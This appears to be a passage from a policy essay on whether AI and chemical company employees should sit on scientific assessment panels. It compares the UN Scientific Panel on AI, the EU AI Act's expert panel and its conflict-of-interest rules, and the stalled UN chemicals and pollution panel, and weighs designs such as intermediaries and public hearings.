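The worry that members will introduce or defend their employers' evidence is harder to test. In the preliminary report, the members illustrate the value of adapting AI to local conditions with a health assistant in a national app that was 93% accurate at first-line patient triage, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". They don't name the product, but they cite a magazine article whose web address identifies it as SberHealth's assistant, which runs on Sberbank's AI model, GigaChat. The Panel member Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank.

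Nobody outside the Panel knows who suggested the example. Another member may have found it, and academics on the Panel also cite their own work. One figure comes from an article that Panel member Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. The figure's source line names him, but the passage on triage doesn't say that the product comes from a member's employer. A government choosing a health system could take the comparison for a neutral finding.

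The Panel had members from three of Anthropic's competitors and still printed four technical claims without a source. The AI Safety Report had no developers' employees among its writers and handled company evidence more carefully. This counts only a little against the idea that insiders make a panel more critical, because the Panel wrote its report in about six weeks, and developers' staff reviewed the AI Safety Report and may have suggested some of its caveats.

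Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media research papers with industry ties clustered in certain subjects, but their finding concerns people who produce studies. Assessors who choose among studies may behave differently. To find out, researchers would need drafts and comments that show who asked to add or remove a source. Neither AI body publishes them. The IPCC does publish its drafts and review comments, so researchers could reasonably start by studying how oil-company reviewers treated their industry's evidence.

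## Whether company employees should be members at all

The dispute is about membership, which gives a company's employee a share in writing and approving the text. Almost nobody thinks that assessors should refuse to talk to AI companies. The UN Scientific Panel allows company employees to be members, but the European Union does not allow them on the scientific panel on AI that it appointed in June 2026. Chemical companies and their critics are having much the same argument over a new UN panel on pollution.

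### The case for membership

A clear statement of the case is ICCA's *Operating Principles Governing the Work of the Panel*, which the International Council of Chemical Associations submitted in 2023, when governments were designing the pollution panel. ICCA wanted the panel to choose experts for their rigour and expertise, whoever employed them. It cautioned against excluding "one affiliation and its unique expertise by default". Applied to AI, the argument needs five premises:

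1. Companies have knowledge that an assessment needs.
2. Their employees can bring that knowledge to the panel.
3. Having them there makes the findings more accurate or more widely accepted.
4. A few such members can't steer the text.
5. No less conflicted source could supply the same knowledge.

Both sides largely accept that companies know things an assessment needs. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes keeping industry off the panel's main committee, but credits industry professionals with "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". *Rethinking the science-policy interface for chemicals, waste, and pollution* (Allan, Borthakur and colleagues, 2025) calls for tight limits on the chemical industry's role, yet agrees that the industry holds valuable data. The article objects that companies decide what to study. A manufacturer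 may study a product's benefits more than its uncertain long-term harms, and it has little incentive to research a chemical it no longer makes, even if the chemical is still in the environment. Similarly, an AI developer has little commercial reason to study an old downloadable model that it has replaced but other people still run.

Employees may be unable to share what they know with a panel. Many have signed confidentiality agreements, and the UN Scientific Panel can only summarise existing research. Allan and colleagues point out that if the pollution panel refuses raw data, as the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, do, companies will have to publish their data before the panel can use them. Once the data are public, academics can assess them too, so the panel has less need for company employees.

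Employees can still contribute know-how. Without revealing any secrets, a developer's scientist could tell colleagues that a well-known benchmark has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models, or that two studies disagree because one gave the model more computing time. This is useful, but much less useful than access to the company's data would be. A member may also know from unpublished tests that a published finding is out of date. She can argue against the finding but can't say why, so her colleagues have to trust her or ignore her without being able to tell whether she is only protecting her employer.

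ICCA assumes that more expertise produces better findings. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, goes further. On its web page *International negotiations*, it calls the participation of industry delegates "vital" and says that industry's contributions help connect science with policy-making. The ozone panels' success with CFCs gives this some support.

Companies may take a report more seriously if their own scientists helped to write it, and other readers may take it less seriously for the same reason. Allan and colleagues worry that treating industry as just another stakeholder would undermine the pollution panel's legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues argue that involving policymakers in drafting helps to win acceptance, but this applies to governments, which have to decide whether to act on the findings. Companies only have to comply with any rules that follow, so their agreement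 is helpful but not essential.

Morse and colleagues' limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group seems to rest on the idea that a small minority can't steer the text. Four of the UN Scientific Panel's forty members work for US technology companies, and the other members could outvote them. But panels usually negotiate instead of voting, which favours persistent members. The UN Scientific Panel also drafts in seven groups, which would average fewer than six members each if everyone joined only one. In a group that small, a member who has trained frontier models may be the only one who can tell whether a technical claim is plausible, and the others may reasonably defer to that person.

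Even a few company authors can damage a report's reputation. Allan and colleagues recall that critics accused industry of having "authored" an IPBES report in 2014. They suggest writing in teams to guard against such accusations. This would help when the team includes someone who knows enough to challenge the company's expert.

The weakest premise is that no source has a smaller conflict of interest. Former employees have much of the same know-how as current ones. Outside testers such as METR, which Anthropic has let read unredacted risk reports, have some of the same information. So do government institutes that test models before release. Companies can also answer a panel's questions without joining it.

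Each of these sources has problems. A former employee's knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and the person may still own shares. Testers need the developers' goodwill, and a government institute may have to follow its government's priorities. But supporters of membership need to show that these sources are worse than a current employee paid by one of the companies under assessment, which looks difficult for most questions. The most likely exception is a very recent technical development that only people inside the companies understand. Even then, a panel could question those people and write the passage without them.

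### The case for exclusion

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, argued the opposite in September 2024. In its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan asked the European Commission to keep every conflict of interest out of the panel it was about to set up.

The argument for excluding employees rests on the claim that they have a stake in what a panel concludes. Under the narrower reading of the IPCC's policy, they don't always have one, since their pay may not depend on the wording of one chapter. They more often do at AI companies, where staff commonly hold shares, but an engineer at a very large company has little to gain personally from a mildly worded sentence about one model. Worries about promotion or loyalty to colleagues may matter more, and these are harder to declare on a form.

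ICCL also has to show that disclosure and recusal can't make such a stake harmless. Shrishak and Ryan quote David Michaels, a former head of the US agency for workplace safety, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and has to be eliminated. ICCA instead recommends rules like those of the IPCC, IPBES and the Montreal Protocol. Michaels's claim seems too sweeping, because company engineers served on the ozone panels for decades and the phase-out of CFCs went well. But recusal works best when the conflicted topic is narrow. A refrigerant maker's employee can leave the room while the committee discusses one gas, but a frontier developer's employee on an AI panel would have to leave for much of the meeting.

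Another premise is that experts with conflicts of interest do harm even if they influence nothing. ICCL warned that if the EU's panel was not objectively impartial, AI companies could use that to challenge decisions based on its advice, and would win, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. The UN Scientific Panel makes no decisions that anyone could challenge in court, so the harm there would be political. Governments that disliked a finding could point to the members' employers, as some did with methyl bromide.

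Exclusion also requires enough good experts without conflicts of interest. ICCL was confident that the Commission could find them, because the EU and its member states fund excellent academics. But in the same letter, Shrishak and Ryan say that AI companies have spent years capturing academia, and they quote a senior US competition official, Jonathan Kanter, who found truly neutral academic experts "increasingly rare". These claims are hard to reconcile. If company money has reached most of the field, a panel without conflicts would be small or lack people who know the subject well.

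The main argument against banning company employees is that academics take company money too, so a ban would exclude only the people whose ties are already obvious. Bak-Coleman's study of social media research suggests that a ban could miss many less visible ties. Another example comes from a 2020 report in *Le Monde*, cited by the environmental groups CIEL and IPEN, on nineteen experts who had lobbied against EU rules on hormone-disrupting chemicals. At least half had recent ties to the chemical, pesticide, food or cosmetics industries.

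A ban on employees isn't sufficient, because academics can also depend on industry money, but it may still be useful. A professor with a grant from Google usually has other funders and a university that will keep paying the salary if Google is displeased. A Google employee depends on Google for the whole salary and needs its permission to do many things, possibly including serving on the panel. Stricter rules for employees are therefore reasonable. But a panel that bans them also needs public declarations of industry funding from its academics, or readers will assume that every remaining member is independent.

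### Does a company job change an expert's judgement?

Both cases depend partly on whether working for an AI company changes how an expert reads evidence about AI. Neither side's documents cite a measurement of this. ICCL cites work on how companies fund academics, and ICCA appeals to the practice of professional bodies. The UN Advisory Body's 2024 survey of experts could have provided some evidence, but its organisers didn't publish a comparison by employer.

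Even that comparison would have been hard to interpret. People who worry less about AI may be more willing to work for AI companies, while people who join a company's safety team may worry more than the average professor. Researchers could isolate the effect of the job by following the same people as they move between universities and companies.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give company and university scientists the same account of a model failing a safety test, vary at random which developer's model it names, and see whether Google's staff find more faults with the test when the model is Google's. The forty members of the UN Scientific Panel would be too few for this, but the companies employ thousands of researchers. The result would show how far individuals favour their employers, but not whether colleagues on a panel would correct them.

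### The EU's ban

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a scientific panel to help the Commission's AI Office enforce it. Among other tasks, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. Unlike the UN Scientific Panel, which is an assessment body, the EU panel advises on enforcement, and its advice can lead to action against a particular company. This gives the EU more reason to be strict about who can be a member.

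Article 68 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, forbids the experts to take instructions from anyone and requires them to declare their interests publicly. The AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts. The Commission then had to write detailed rules. Its first version barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in an AI provider, according to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). ICCL praised this and asked the Commission to add that anyone who declared a conflict would be ineligible.

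The Commission instead relaxed the rule. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) describes the requirement as narrowed from having no conflict of interest at all to being independent of AI providers. The final text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

| Subject | Draft of October 2024 | Regulation of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for selection | No conflict of interest | Independence from AI providers |
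| Job at an AI provider | Banned | Banned during the term |
| Contract with an AI provider | Banned if it created an interest | Banned during the term if it could affect independence |
| Shares in an AI provider | Banned | Declared if they might seem to compromise independence |

Article 10 requires an expert to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider only if this could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) omits that condition. Read literally, the call would have excluded many AI experts because they pay for ChatGPT and so have a contract with a provider.

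The ban applies from the moment of application, with no waiting period, so a researcher who had left OpenAI a week earlier could apply. The application form partly makes up for this, because candidates had to declare jobs, consultancies and research support from the past five years, including support to the institution where they work. Many computer scientists would have support of that last kind to declare. The Commission publishes all the declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules.

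The Commission appointed sixty experts, the maximum allowed, and announced them in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to its *AI Scientific Panel* page, most work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Pouget's co-authors, as their chair. The Commission appointed an advisory forum at the same time, with seats for industry, academia and civil society. ICCL had suggested putting experts with conflicts of interest on the forum if the Commission ran short of independent ones.

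ICCL was therefore right that the EU could fill a panel without company employees, even though the rules reserve at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and three neighbouring countries. The panel also seems knowledgeable about frontier AI. Its members include Bengio, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Two other members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models and on self-improving AI systems.

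Some of these experts have indirect ties that a ban on employees doesn't cover. When OpenAI has Apollo test a model, the arrangement is between two organisations, so Article 10 doesn't obviously apply to an Apollo employee. ICCL would presumably have preferred to exclude such people. But a panel that advises on testing frontier models would be much weaker without anyone who had tested one, and the public declarations let outsiders see these ties.

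The EU's rule would remove at least four members of the UN Scientific Panel, those from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Savarese would lose his seat even though he is also a Stanford professor.

However, the EU's experts can get information from companies in a way that the UN's experts cannot. A member in charge of a task, with the support of a third of the panel, can ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and only the few members working on the task see the developer's response. ICCL wanted the references to trade secrets removed, and asked for deadlines and published reasons for refusals. Even with the limits on requests and access, a panel that can obtain a company's test results needs the company's employees much less.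 The EU's experience therefore shows that excluding them is practical, but the UN might lose more by doing so.

### The fight over the chemicals panel

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. The chemical industry and its critics both wanted the panel to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but they disagreed about what should happen to an expert who had a conflict. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) wanted the panel to copy the IPCC and the Montreal Protocol, both of which have let company employees write reports.

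Thirty-five scientists led by Andreas Schäffer of RWTH Aachen University saw the IPCC's record as part of the problem. In the Green Science Policy Institute's *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023), they mention fossil-fuel employees as co-authors of major climate reports. Schäffer compared industry's participation to a fox guarding a henhouse and noted that the World Health Organization had restricted the tobacco industry's role in its work on smoking. The group asked for strict rules and regular audits, and wanted the panel to distinguish conflicts of interest from biases and legitimate interests.

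The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. A panel on smoking can do without cigarette makers, because independent doctors can study smokers. But around 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are on the market, and for many the manufacturer may have the only data. Schäffer's side has an answer in a summary from Stockholm University, which recommends keeping experts with conflicts of interest out of the panel's decisions and core work while still letting them contribute. A company toxicologist could then explain a study to the panel's authors but couldn't be an author.

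Governments founded the panel in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025 without settling the matter. They left a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the panel's first session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). More than 700 people attended that session in Geneva, but delegates agreed on only 12 of 50 rules of procedure and never adopted an agenda, so they could not take up the policy. Much of the trouble came from disputes between states. Russia opposed a vote that its candidate for a leadership post might lose, and several countries refused to use the Environment Assembly's rules in the meantime.

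The International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), a campaign network, had wanted a policy strong enough to stop experts with industry links from shaping the assessments, according to its *UN chemicals panel talks end with little progress*. When the session closed, IPEN complained in *Science-Policy Panel Talks Close, with Little Talk of Science or Policy* (2026) that delegates had spent almost the whole week on procedure.

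Ninety of the panel's member states met informally in Bangkok at the start of October 2026 to work on the rules. The Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) announces an online briefing on the results for 14 December. The first session has yet to resume, so as of early December the panel has no conflict-of-interest policy and has not started an assessment. One observer in Geneva thought 2030 would be a very ambitious date for the first assessment.

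The delay is weak evidence for either side's view of company experts, because governments never reached that question. But it suggests that leaving the question open is risky. The UN Scientific Panel on AI began work within a year of its founding because governments chose its members first and left most of the rules to those members. For the chemicals panel, governments must agree on rules first. Allan and colleagues also observe that states with large oil and chemical industries opposed several parts of the chemicals panel's design, including work on preventing pollution. A ban on company employees would not address the interests that governments themselves bring to the negotiations.

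### Designs in between

Morse and colleagues proposed a UN panel with several layers. People with industry ties would have less power in layers closer to the main report.

| Body | Size | People with industry ties | Role in the annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of governments | 40 states | Not addressed | Approves it and can change wording by a two-thirds vote |
| Expert committee | 15–20 | None | Writes it |
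| Four working groups | 15–20 each | At most 3 in each | Write the half-yearly reports behind it |
| Industry council | Not fixed | All | Discusses drafts and can add a footnote if unanimous |

The expert committee would exclude current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who earn significant sums from either, but not former employees. Read strictly, the ban on government employees might also exclude professors who are civil servants, as many in Europe are. The limit of three would allow at most twelve people with industry ties among the 60 to 80 working-group experts. The more detailed version of the proposal also counts experts with civil society ties towards this limit, so the number from industry could be lower.

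Three company employees in a working group of fifteen would make up a fifth of its members, twice the share that employees of US technology companies have on the UN Scientific Panel. Morse and colleagues also wanted the working groups to decide by consensus, which would let those three delay a passage they disliked. As a protection, a committee without industry ties could still write the annual report differently at the next stage. Morse and colleagues also wanted the groups to present all credible positions, so company experts might find it easier to add a view than to remove one.

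An industry council that mixed developers with businesses that only use AI would seldom agree unanimously, so its footnotes would probably be rare. Governments would have good reason to read them. The council would meet at least three times a year, and Morse and colleagues thought companies might share more in regular meetings than in occasional ones. Governments adopted neither the layers nor the council.

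Pouget and colleagues divided the work differently, between two reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent academics would control the text of a yearly report on advanced AI. They suggested that "trusted intermediaries" collect company information such as test results and usage figures, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass the result to the academics. They thought government AI safety institutes could do this. Allan and colleagues suggested something similar for chemicals. Industry associations would pool and anonymize companies' forecasts before the panel used them to look for future problems.

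An intermediary solves the confidentiality problem better than a company member does, since it can pass on figures that an employee could not mention. It also keeps the company out of the drafting. But someone has to decide what to remove, and readers can't check that decision. An industry association is a poor choice because it works for the companies. Pooling the figures also hides differences between developers, which a government may want to know about. And companies could still hold back unfavourable results. Pouget and colleagues mention reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that share information as possible incentives, but only governments can provide those.

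The EU panel's rules include a simpler procedure that needs no new law. Three members can ask for a hearing on a particular subject, where companies and others give evidence. The Commission must then publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The UN Scientific Panel could do something similar when it next consults outside experts. A Google DeepMind engineer could then explain how a safety test works and answer members' questions, and readers would know that the explanation came from Google DeepMind.
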